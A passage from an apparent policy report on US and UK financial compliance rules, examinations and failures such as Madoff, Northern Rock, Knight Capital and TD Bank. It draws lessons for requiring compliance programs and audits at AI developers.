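This amendment's documentation duty applied to all registered advisers, but the SEC had adopted it in the same package as new rules for advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds. Industry associations challenged the package in court, and on June 5, 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit unanimously struck down all of it (Morgan Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC Private Fund Adviser Rules in Full*, 2024).

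The Fifth Circuit (2024) rejected both of the main statutory provisions the SEC had relied on. It held that section 211(h) of the Advisers Act concerns retail customers, not investors in private funds. Section 206(4) lets the SEC prescribe ways to prevent fraud, but the court read it to require the SEC to define the fraudulent practice first. The court mentioned the documentation duty only in passing and gave no separate reason for striking it down. The SEC had stated in its release that if a court found one provision of the rules invalid, the others should survive. But the court concluded that because the SEC had lacked authority to adopt the package, "no part of it can stand".

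The documentation duty had been in force for less than seven months. In November 2024, the SEC's *Private Fund Advisers; Documentation of Registered Investment Adviser Compliance Reviews* (2024) restored the rule's earlier wording.

An adviser that reviews its program today without keeping a written record does not violate Rule 206(4)-7 for that reason alone. But it will struggle to convince an examiner that the review took place, and whoever does the next review won't know what the last one found. The decision may also have strengthened some claims of privilege, because the SEC's response to those claims relied partly on its rules requiring the record.

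The court's reading of section 206(4) could make all of Rule 206(4)-7 vulnerable to legal challenge, because the rule rests on the same section and covers every kind of violation of the Advisers Act without defining a particular fraud. Nobody had asked the court to strike down the rule, which dates from 2003 and remains in force. A legislature that wants written reviews from AI developers can avoid this problem by putting the duty in the statute itself.

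### The compliance officer's authority

In its 2003 release, the SEC wrote that an adviser's chief compliance officer should know the Advisers Act well and have enough seniority and authority to make others follow the policies. The rule only requires the adviser to designate someone. It sets no budget for the officer, does not require her to report to a board, and does not stop the firm's owner from dismissing her. The adviser can give the title to an executive who already has another job. In 2020, SEC examiners listed officers with too little time or authority among common deficiencies.

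A mutual fund's chief compliance officer has stronger protection. The fund's board controls her appointment and dismissal and must approve her pay, including any bonus. The SEC told boards to make sure that managers were not using her pay to punish her for reporting a problem. She must meet the independent directors at least once a year without managers present. She must also give the board a written annual report covering every material compliance matter since the last report. The SEC first proposed covering only matters that led to corrective action, but it dropped that limit because a fund could have kept a failure out of the report by not correcting it.

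The SEC chose not to require that a fund's compliance officer work only for the fund. Most funds have no employees and rely on an adviser to run them. An officer outside the adviser would get much of her information from its senior managers, who would be unlikely to consult her before making a business decision. So the officer will often work for the adviser she oversees, and the fund board's control over her job and pay is meant to keep her independent. A safety officer at an AI company would face the same tension. She could learn of a planned training run months before it starts, but her salary would depend on the people who want to start it.

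### When the officer is personally liable

Rule 206(4)-7 binds the adviser, not its chief compliance officer. To penalize the officer, the SEC must usually show that she helped cause the firm's violation or failed to supervise someone who broke the law. She can be a cause of a violation if she should have known that her act or omission would contribute to it, so negligence may be enough. Failure to supervise applies only to supervisors, and the SEC said in its 2003 release that the title of chief compliance officer does not by itself make someone a supervisor. However, an officer with the power to compel others looks more like a supervisor than one who only gives advice, so the authority the SEC wants her to have can increase her personal risk.

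In 2015, SEC Commissioner Daniel Gallagher voted against two settlements with compliance officers at investment advisers. He argued that the SEC was moving toward strict liability (liability without fault) for compliance officers under a rule that addresses only the firm.

Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, described a narrower practice in an October 2023 speech. According to *Chief Compliance Officers in the Spotlight* (2023), he said the SEC may charge a compliance officer in three circumstances: she took part in misconduct unrelated to her compliance work, such as insider trading; she misled regulators, for instance by backdating a memo to make it look as if a review had taken place; or there was a "wholesale failure" to carry out her compliance responsibilities. He added that the SEC does not second-guess good-faith judgments made after reasonable inquiry and analysis.

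Such cases are uncommon. Grewal called them "exceedingly rare", as quoted in *SEC Enforcement Division Director Clarifies Approach to Compliance Officer Liability* (Bandy, DiCanio and colleagues, 2023), and said there had been "only a handful", according to Bressler's *SEC Enforcement Chief Issues Reminder Concerning Compliance Officer Liability*. Officers worry mainly about the third circumstance, because "wholesale failure" is not a term in the Advisers Act and nobody can say exactly where it begins. Writing a full set of policies and never testing any of them might count as a wholesale failure. Testing nine policies out of ten and missing the one that matters probably should not, but the missed test will look worse after a large fraud.

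In June 2021, the New York City Bar Association tried to make the standard more precise by proposing a framework for the SEC and similar regulators to use when deciding whether to charge a chief compliance officer (Nicodemus, 2021). The framework has 12 factors that support a charge and three that count against one, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Proposed Framework Seeks to Better Define Liability for Chief Compliance Officers* (2022). If a regulator suspected a wholesale failure, it would ask whether the officer had made a good-faith effort, whether the failure concerned a central part of the program, whether it had persisted despite chances to fix it, and whether the SEC had published guidance on the subject. A shortage of resources would count in the officer's favor.

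These factors answer several complaints from compliance officers, who object that regulators judge them with hindsight and that they take the blame for management's budgets and decisions. They also warn that capable people will refuse the job if an honest mistake can end a career. The framework still allows charges against officers who commit fraud, obstruct an investigation or neglect their work on a large scale. The objection that a special standard would shield officers who do their work badly therefore applies mainly to ordinary carelessness, and in those cases the firm is still liable for its inadequate program.

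NSCP (2023) supports the City Bar's framework, including what it describes as a recklessness standard, but wants examiners and investigators to consider the firm's treatment of compliance before the officer's own conduct. Its surveys indicate that many firms still treat compliance as a cost center and deny it the support, resources or authority it needs. Considering the firm first is sensible, because penalizing an officer who asked for staff and was refused would leave the cause of the failure in place. This approach would also reward officers for putting such requests in writing, which they should do anyway.

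In July 2022, SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce previewed how the framework might work in a statement on a case against an adviser's compliance officer. Peirce had been one of the SEC staff lawyers listed as contacts for the 2003 rule. Also in 2022, FINRA made clear that a broker's chief compliance officer is liable for failures of supervision only if the firm has given her supervisory duties. Neither Peirce's statement nor Grewal's speech binds the SEC, so a later enforcement director could bring more cases without changing any rule.

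### What the chief executive signs

Some rules require the chief executive to certify the program, so that the person with the most control over budgets and promotions cannot leave it entirely to the compliance officer. These certifications commit the signer to different things, even though they sound alike.

The market access rule's certification is the most demanding because the chief executive certifies that the controls themselves comply with the rule. If a broker's systems lack a required control, the certification is false, even if the firm ran its compliance meetings diligently.

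Under FINRA's Rule 3130, a broker's chief executive certifies that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify its compliance policies and supervisory procedures. The executive must also have met with the chief compliance officer in the past twelve months to discuss those processes. A report to the firm's board and audit committee must describe the processes, including how the firm carries them out, how often, and who is responsible, but it need not include any conclusions the firm reached by following them. An executive could therefore truthfully certify that the firm tests its procedures in a year when most of the tests went badly.

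The Volcker rule restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investment in hedge funds and private equity funds. At banks with the largest trading operations, the chief executive must attest in writing each year that the bank has processes to establish, maintain, enforce, review, test and modify its compliance program. The processes must be reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the rule. Like FINRA's requirement, this one concerns processes, but it adds "enforce" to FINRA's list, and the attestation goes to the regulator.

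The SEC faulted the trading firm Knight Capital for the wording of its certification under the market access rule. The firm vouched for its processes but did not state that its controls complied with the rule.

Chief executives prefer to certify processes because no one person can know whether every control at a large firm works on a given day. They often ask their subordinates to sign similar statements first and rely on those. This spreads responsibility downward, which can be useful if each manager checks her own area before signing, but managers may also sign on the assumption that someone else has checked. A certification is more likely to change behavior if the signer must first read the test results, but FINRA's rule does not require the report to include them.

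### Who tests the program

The current AML rule lets a bank choose an employee or an outsider as its tester. According to FinCEN's 2026 proposal, the rule does not explicitly require the tester to be qualified. The withdrawn 2024 proposal would have required qualified testers and periodic tests. If regulators can act only on a bank's most serious implementation failures, as FinCEN now proposes, more of the smaller failures will be left for these tests to catch.

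"Independent" here means independent of the work being tested. Under FINRA's AML rule for brokers, the tester may not perform the functions being tested, serve as the firm's designated AML officer, or report to anyone who does either job. The tester must also have a working knowledge of the Bank Secrecy Act. A broker too small to meet the reporting condition may use someone who does report to those people, but it must have written procedures for handling the conflict, send the results to someone more senior where possible, and document why it had no better choice. Banking regulators expect a bank's tester to report directly to the board or to a committee made up mainly of outside directors.

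None of these conditions makes the tester independent of the firm. An internal auditor may have no role in the AML program and still want a promotion from the executives who run it. An outside consultant would like the bank to hire her again. The bank also decides what she examines and how much time she has, so it can keep her away from the weakest part of the program without asking her to write anything false. If her consulting firm helped design the monitoring system, she is partly testing her colleagues' work.

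In 2014, New York's Department of Financial Services found that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had weakened a report meant for regulators under pressure from its client, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ. The bank had hired the firm to review past wire transfers, and the firm removed a warning about the bank's practice of deleting information from payments connected to sanctioned countries. This was a special review rather than a routine anti-money-laundering test, but in both, the client chooses and pays the reviewer and may see a draft before the regulator does.

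Regulators could reduce the problem by choosing the tester themselves, or by requiring the bank's board to choose one and replace it every few years. They could also ask for the tester's drafts and working papers to see whether any findings were dropped before the final report. But a tester appointed by the regulator may know less about the bank, and each new firm has to learn the business again. The problem is harder to solve under laws that require audits of AI developers, because few people outside the leading companies know enough to test their models, and many of those who do may hope to work for one of those companies.

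FinCEN has delayed its anti-money-laundering program rule for investment advisers until January 1, 2028. Once the rule applies, an adviser will need an independent test of its controls against money laundering, while it continues to conduct its own reviews of its controls against cheating clients.

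## What outside examination adds

Examination is inspection by the regulator's own staff, who can begin without suspecting wrongdoing and can demand records the firm would rather not share. Unlike the firm's internal reviewers and the consultants it hires, examiners don't depend on the firm for pay or access. In US finance, examination ranges from an occasional visit to a small adviser to a permanent team at a large bank.

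### How the SEC examines an adviser

The SEC's Division of Examinations chooses which advisers to examine mainly by risk. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Risk Alert to Investment Advisers* lists factors that SEC staff described in 2023, including earlier examination findings, disciplinary history, complaints, conflicts of interest, changes in leadership and the time since the last examination. Staff look for these signs in advisers' disclosure forms and in data the SEC buys from outside vendors.

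The first document request to an adviser selected for examination typically has 69 items, and Lameer Inc's *SEC Division of Examinations releases Risk Alert for Investment Advisers* reproduces many of them. Examiners ask for the firm's list of compliance risks, its policies, the tests it ran, any consultants' reports and its annual reviews. They also ask for raw data, such as the record of every trade, which lets them repeat the firm's own tests. If an adviser reports that it found no favoritism between its pension and hedge fund clients, an examiner can check that finding against the trade records.

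The SEC published a new examination handbook on October 1, 2026. Firms generally have two weeks to produce the first documents, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026). Examiners then conduct interviews, often visit the firm, and hold an exit conference, where they discuss possible deficiencies and the firm can correct misunderstandings. WilmerHale's *New Handbook, Familiar Playbook* (2026) reports that the handbook calls for staff to bring "an accessible and collaborative mindset, not an adversarial one". Staff do not record the meetings or let firms use AI notetakers in them.

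By statute (text on Justia), SEC staff have 180 days after the on-site work to tell the firm the outcome, though they can extend the deadline in complex cases. If they found problems, they send a deficiency letter, which the firm typically must answer within 30 days. The letter is private and carries no penalty, but it leaves a dated warning in the firm's files. Examiners refer more serious violations to the Division of Enforcement, according to a 2009 SEC description of the program.

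### How many advisers the SEC reaches

The SEC examined 13 percent of investment advisers in fiscal year 2025 and expected to examine 9 percent in fiscal 2026 and 11 percent in fiscal 2027. Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026) cites these figures from the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan* (2026). From 2020 through 2024, the share stayed between 14 and 16 percent. In fiscal 2023, the SEC examined 2,362 advisers, according to Private Funds CFO's *SEC*.

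The SEC counts more than 16,300 advisers, about twice as many as in 2003. Examining nine percent of them a year would cover fewer than 1,500 firms, which is less than the SEC examined in the year before it proposed the compliance rule. At that rate, an average adviser would wait eleven years between examinations, compared with five at the earlier rate. The average is somewhat misleading because staff examine risky firms more often than others.

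Staffing explains much of the decline. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counts 1,079 people in the Division of Examinations at the end of fiscal 2024 and finds that 14 percent of them left over the following year. Bureaucracy Times, citing the budget document, reports that the division had 1,066 full-time positions in fiscal 2025 and 942 in fiscal 2026, and requested 952 for 2027. Its staff also cover brokers, funds, clearing agencies and others, more than 34,000 registrants according to the SEC (2026). Of the 61 SEC employees GAO interviewed across the agency, 33 said departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them. SEC officials maintained that the agency could still do its oversight work but conceded that gaps in skills might take time to show, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *The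 Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025).

The percentage of firms examined is an imperfect measure of oversight. The SEC's figure includes narrow examinations prompted by a single tip, and an agency can raise its percentage by picking small, simple firms. The inspector general found a similar problem in the program for brokers, where planning relied so heavily on numerical targets that it may have drawn attention away from risk. If a regulator had only a handful of AI developers to watch, the percentage examined would show even less about how thorough its examinations were.

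### Examiners who stay at the bank

Federal regulators examine the largest US banks continuously. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) assigns resident teams to the biggest national banks, and the Federal Reserve has dedicated teams for their parent companies. The teams read board papers and internal audit reports, meet managers throughout the year and carry out targeted reviews, for example of how a bank estimates losses on its commercial property loans.

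Examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium and prevent it from buying other companies. When examiners want something fixed, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the board must ensure is corrected. If the bank delays, they can move to a formal order. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed to reserve matters requiring attention largely for violations of law and for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances.

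The law makes the examiners' ratings and findings confidential. Secrecy encourages managers to be candid and keeps a downgrade from setting off a run on the bank. It also prevents depositors, investors and journalists from telling whether the examiners are doing their job until a bank fails and someone publishes a review.

A resident team learns far more than a visiting one, but it may come to see things as the bank does. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, led an internal review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. Agencies rotate their staff partly for this reason, although they lose some knowledge of the bank each time.

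### Whether closer supervision changes conduct

Regulators choose which firms to supervise heavily, and those firms may have been worse to begin with. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly supervised firms therefore can't show the effect of supervision. Three studies avoid this problem.

Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, studied the effect of moving "midsize" advisers, those managing between $25 million and $100 million, from SEC oversight to state regulators under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. They compared the change in client complaints against these advisers with the change for advisers who stayed with the SEC. This removes the effect of events such as a falling stock market, which would raise complaints in both groups. Complaints against the advisers who moved rose by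 30 to 40 percent of the baseline probability. If one adviser in 100 would normally attract a complaint in a given period, about 1.3 or 1.4 in 100 would do so after the move.

The increase in complaints was larger where state regulators had fewer resources, among advisers located farther from the regulator, and among advisers with past complaints and more conflicts of interest. An early draft, *Who Should Regulate Financial Advisors?*, concluded that misconduct itself had increased. The pattern supports that conclusion over the possibility that clients just found it easier to complain to a state office. The study is less clear about which part of SEC oversight had mattered. Rule 206(4)-7 covers only advisers who must register with the SEC, so those who moved to state oversight were no longer subject to the rule's compliance-program mandate or to SEC examinations.

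*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by the New York Fed economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares similar banks that received different amounts of attention from examiners. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, so a bank of a given size may be among the largest in one district and unremarkable in another. Records of examiners' working hours showed that top-ranked banks in a district receive more attention than their size, complexity and risk would explain. The economists matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in downturns, yet they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The result depends on the matching, since being a prominent local bank might itself encourage caution. All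 the banks already had examiners, so the study cannot show what would happen without them.

The third study tested whether it matters who does the examining. Federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that neither the banks nor the examiners choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compared the CAMELS ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. The study attributed the gap to the weight that state examiners gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources.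 It found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped the banks would hire them.

The ratings depended on the examiner even when the bank and the rules were the same. Deciding whether a compliance program is "reasonably designed" leaves more room for judgment than assessing a bank's loan book, so two examiners could easily disagree as much about the same program. The agency a legislature chooses and the budget it provides may matter as much as the wording of the mandate.

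### Madoff: examiners who did not check with anyone else

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money while sending out statements of trades that never took place. When it collapsed in December 2008, those statements showed about $65 billion. The SEC's inspector general, in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), counted six substantive complaints to the agency between 1992 and 2008, along with three examinations and two investigations. The SEC did not confirm with an outsider that the trades existed in any of those examinations or investigations.

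That check would have been easy. In one examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for independent trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. An expert working for the inspector general concluded that the reply would have exposed the fraud. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, the central depository where his shares would have been held, but they did not follow it up. He later told the inspector general that he had expected them to call the depository the following Monday and discover the fraud.

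The examiners were mostly inexperienced, and many concentrated on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers, which was closer to what they knew. Teams from Washington and New York examined him at the same time without knowing of each other, until Madoff told them. A rival money manager, Harry Markopolos, had sent the SEC a long list of reasons to think the returns were impossible. When Madoff's answers contradicted each other, staff often did not follow up. The inspector general found no evidence of corruption or interference by senior officials.

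The examinations also did harm, because Madoff cited them to hesitant investors as evidence that he was honest. The firm also had internal controls on paper. Its chief compliance officer, Madoff's brother Peter, pleaded guilty in 2012 and admitted creating records of compliance reviews he had never carried out. A regulator that checked only whether reviews were on file would not have detected the fabrication.

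The SEC tightened its custody rules in 2009, and independent accountants now make surprise checks on many advisers who control clients' assets. An examiner at an AI company could apply the same principle by checking the company's summary of its safety tests against the underlying logs. The company produces both, but thousands of consistent logs are much harder to invent than a paragraph about them. It would be better still for the examiner to rerun a few of the tests.

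### Northern Rock: supervisors who rarely looked

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the best-known practitioner of principles-based regulation. Its eleven principles required firms, among other things, to maintain adequate financial resources. The approach depended on supervisors who would question how managers chose to comply.

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Newcastle, grew from about £16 billion of assets at the end of 1997 to £101 billion at the end of 2006. Less than a quarter of its funding came from ordinary depositors. It raised most of the rest in the money markets and by selling bundles of its mortgages to investors. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace that funding. News of emergency support from the Bank of England started a run in September, and the government nationalized the bank in February 2008.

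The FSA's internal audit division published *The Supervision of Northern Rock: a lessons learned review* that March. In 2006 the FSA had put the bank on a 36-month cycle between full risk assessments, the longest it allowed, and had given it no program of risks to correct. Three heads of department were responsible for the bank in under three years. The FSA had not required the supervisors to produce any developed financial analysis for the panel that approved their assessment, so nobody had to write down what would happen if the bank could no longer raise funding. The supervisors kept no record of some meetings. The auditors also faulted the team for failing to press management about its business model as market conditions changed, and faulted senior staff for not noticing. Northern Rock was an extreme case among the firms they reviewed, though they found some of the same weaknesses in the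 supervision of others.

The FSA had the bank's figures and the power to demand more liquidity, so its supervision may have failed under any kind of rule. But the broad principle made weak supervision more damaging. Under a detailed rule, such as a minimum share of stable funding, a junior supervisor could have noticed a breach without forming a view of the bank's strategy. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Northern Rock's managers seem to have believed in their model, which is harder for such an approach to handle than dishonesty.

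The FSA hired more supervisors and began to challenge firms' business models directly. In 2013 Parliament replaced it with two bodies, one to oversee the soundness of banks and insurers and one to oversee conduct. The conduct regulator still uses broad principles, and in 2023 it added one that requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

### Living wills: a plan the regulator reads before the disaster

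A resolution plan, or living will, is a bank's own description of how it could fail without a public bailout or a wider panic. Dodd-Frank requires the plan, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC review it at set intervals. It is closer to an AI safety framework than any other document financial firms must write, because it describes what a company would do in a severe event that has not yet happened. An adviser's manual, by contrast, covers everyday trades.

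The bank must show how its parent company could go through ordinary bankruptcy while essential services, such as payments, continued. It maps its subsidiaries, identifies which ones the economy needs, and estimates how much cash and capital each would require. The two agencies then decide whether the plan is credible. If both find it is not, they name the deficiencies and set a deadline for fixing them. A bank that misses the deadline can face higher capital requirements or limits on its growth, and after two more years the agencies can order it to sell parts of its business.

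The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012. In August 2014 the Fed and the FDIC criticized the second round of plans from eleven American and foreign banks. The plans rested on unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and foreign regulators would behave, and the banks had not made the structural changes that an orderly failure would need. The FDIC's board found the plans not credible, but the Fed did not join in that finding, so the agencies could not impose the statutory penalties. Both agencies still demanded improvements.

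The agencies made their first joint finding in April 2016, against Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They disagreed about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and neither agency rejected Citigroup's plan. The five banks had until October to fix the deficiencies, and four did. In December the agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restriction in April 2017, after Wells Fargo filed an acceptable revision.

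Under this pressure, the banks changed their structure and finances as well as their documents. They closed or merged subsidiaries so that a bankruptcy court would have fewer to sort out. They moved shared functions such as technology and payroll into units that could keep running after the parent failed, set aside cash and capital for their main subsidiaries, and signed contracts committing the parent to support them. Large banks also agreed to an industry protocol under which trading partners would wait briefly before canceling derivatives contracts with a failing bank, unlike in 2008, when many of Lehman Brothers' partners canceled at once.

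None of the eight largest US banks has failed since, so nobody knows whether their plans would work. Switzerland had a plan for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but its authorities chose to arrange a takeover by UBS instead. The US agencies have continued to find faults in the banks' plans. In June 2024 they identified weaknesses in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan would unwind their derivatives. The FDIC thought Citigroup's weakness made its plan not credible, but the Fed again disagreed, so the milder finding applied.

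Congress and the agencies had meanwhile reduced the burden. A 2018 law raised the general threshold for these plans from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion but let the Fed include some smaller banks. Under a rule adopted in 2019, the eight largest US banks file every two years and other covered banks every three, alternating between a full plan and a shorter one on topics the agencies select.

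### Silicon Valley Bank's plan

The requirement did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank's parent, which had $212 billion in assets at the end of 2022. The bank itself had to file a plan under a separate FDIC rule for large insured banks. It submitted its first plan in December 2022 and failed three months later. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and were trying to take out about $100 billion more the next day, when the authorities closed the bank.

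The plan did little to make the failure orderly. The FDIC found no acceptable buyer that weekend. On Sunday the government used an emergency power to protect every depositor, including those with balances above the $250,000 insurance limit, who held the great majority of the money. First Citizens Bank bought most of the business about two weeks later, and the FDIC initially estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

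Requiring a firm to correct a problem does little good if the firm can leave it uncorrected while the danger grows. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April. Supervisors had identified weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk and were still preparing to downgrade that part of its rating when it failed. The review blamed them for being slow to understand how serious the problems were and then slow to force the bank to fix them.

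In June 2024 the FDIC rewrote its rule on resolution plans based on the bank failures of spring 2023. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets had to file full plans, generally every three years, and could no longer assume they would be sold over the first weekend after failing. They also had to show that they could quickly give bidders the information they needed to make an offer. In April 2025, under new leadership, the FDIC waived parts of the rule, including the requirement to describe a hypothetical failure, and asked banks to focus on the practical information it would need to sell them.

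## How written programs failed in practice

On November 19, 2020, the SEC's examination staff published a risk alert listing the deficiencies they often found in investment advisers' compliance programs. By then, Rule 206(4)-7 had required written programs for sixteen years, and most of the firms had one. The alert groups the deficiencies under six headings, but nearly all of them fit one of five patterns.

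Some advisers used off-the-shelf manuals with passages unrelated to their business, or took over an affiliated broker's policies without adapting them. Other firms gave compliance too few resources. Their chief compliance officers held several other jobs, sometimes at other companies, and had little time for compliance. Some officers lacked authority. They could not see reports of unusual trades or the firm's contracts with its main clients, and executives made decisions without consulting them.

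Examiners also found firms that did not follow their own policies. These firms did not train their staff, review their advertisements or test their business continuity plans, although their manuals required it. Some programs had not kept up with changes in the business. Either the manual was out of date, or the firm had grown larger and more complex without hiring compliance staff or buying better systems.

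A written program can fail in the document itself, when the text is copied or outdated, or in its execution, when people ignore a policy. A shortage of money or authority can cause either failure, since an officer with no time will neither revise the manual nor check that people follow it. The alert named no firms and gave no figures for how common each deficiency was. Enforcement orders do name firms, and the best record who knew about the problem and when.

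### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of August 1, 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. It is a settled order, and Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.

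The fault was in SMARS, the Knight program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones, depending on where shares were available, and sent them to the exchanges. SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders without end if anything switched it back on.

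The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new program for small investors' orders on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

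At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending a group of Knight employees emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight could have fixed the mistake before trading began by updating one machine.

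When trading opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and sent millions of orders in response, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

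Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technology staff tried to find the problem while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and orders reaching those servers then activated Power Peg there too. By about 10:15, Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors were buying and selling at distorted prices.

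Several ordinary controls would have limited the damage. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. The account where the trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic block enforced it. The screen managers used to monitor the firm's positions gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight capped the price of its orders, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

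Knight had reason to strengthen its controls before the technician missed a server, although the need for a second technician is easier to see in hindsight. Other groups at the firm already had written procedures for installing code, and the market access rule expressly required Knight to block orders that would exceed a preset capital limit. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks ran a weekend disaster drill with test data and was still using the data when trading began on Monday. That mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

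Knight's compliance reviews had the same narrow focus. Before the rule took effect in 2011, staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that Knight complied. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later reviews followed written procedures, but employees disagreed about whether some of these required them to evaluate a control or just to note that it existed. The reviewers also lost considerable time correcting the firm's description of its own controls, which left out an important trading desk until July 2012.

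The chief executive signed the annual certification in March 2012, knowing that staff were still revising that description. The certification referred to "processes" instead of controls, which the SEC accepted was a drafting error. The chief executive had not noticed the error and believed that the controls complied. Eight senior employees, who had signed supporting statements with a similar error, believed the same. With the correct wording, the certification would have been false. None of the nine signers had evidence about the missing control, because no review had looked for it.

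Of the five patterns, Knight's case most closely fits that of a program that did not keep up with the business. The firm changed its trading code repeatedly while its compliance staff checked a list of old controls. The written program was more at fault than its execution, because the August 1 loss could occur without anyone breaking a Knight procedure. Nobody knew about the eighth server, although 97 emails had mentioned the problem. Knight also had a financial motive to prevent the failure. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million in the first case under the market access rule, less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost.

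### TD Bank

TD Bank had strong evidence that its anti-money-laundering program was failing and chose not to pay to fix it. In October 2024 the bank, the tenth largest in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to fail to maintain a proper program and to file inaccurate reports of cash transactions. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD admitted as part of its plea, says parts of the program "appeared adequate on paper". TD had an officer with the right credentials, written policies against money laundering and some of the necessary controls.

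A large bank handles too many payments for people to read, so it runs them through software that applies rules known as scenarios. One scenario might flag any business that deposits an unusual amount of cash within a week. Analysts then review the flagged payments and report suspicious ones to FinCEN. But from about 2011, TD did not use its software to screen domestic ACH transfers (the electronic payments that carry most salaries and bills), most checks, or transfers between TD accounts.

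Between January 1, 2018, and April 12, 2024, TD's monitoring software missed 14.6 billion transactions worth more than $18.3 trillion, or 92 percent of the bank's transactions by number and 74 percent by value. Many of them carried little risk, but TD had no good basis for saying which ones, because it had not systematically reviewed the exclusions since 2008.

The main reason was TD's limit on spending. Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, which they called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US AML program in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, although its profits rose about 26 percent over that period. In 2019 the head of AML for the whole group wrote to a senior executive about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance. Yet he and the officer in charge of the US program both took credit in their self-assessments for staying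 within the flat budget. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that TD knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers. TD admitted only the FinCEN findings that were also in its plea.

A new scenario costs money to build and then to run, because analysts have to review its alerts. From 2014 until late 2022, TD added none and removed at least nine. When staff wanted to update the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of alerts. According to FinCEN, AML managers in late 2021 called new scenarios "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

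TD's handling of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a control can be in place yet detect almost nothing. TD launched Zelle for personal customers in April 2017 and did not screen the payments for about three years. In August 2020 it added Zelle to two monitoring scenarios written for wire transfers. These flagged a customer who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Customers could hardly ever trigger the scenarios, because TD's own rules limited each customer to $10,000 of Zelle payments in any thirty days. When OCC bank examiners asked about Zelle in July 2021, TD told them it had scenario-based monitoring in place.

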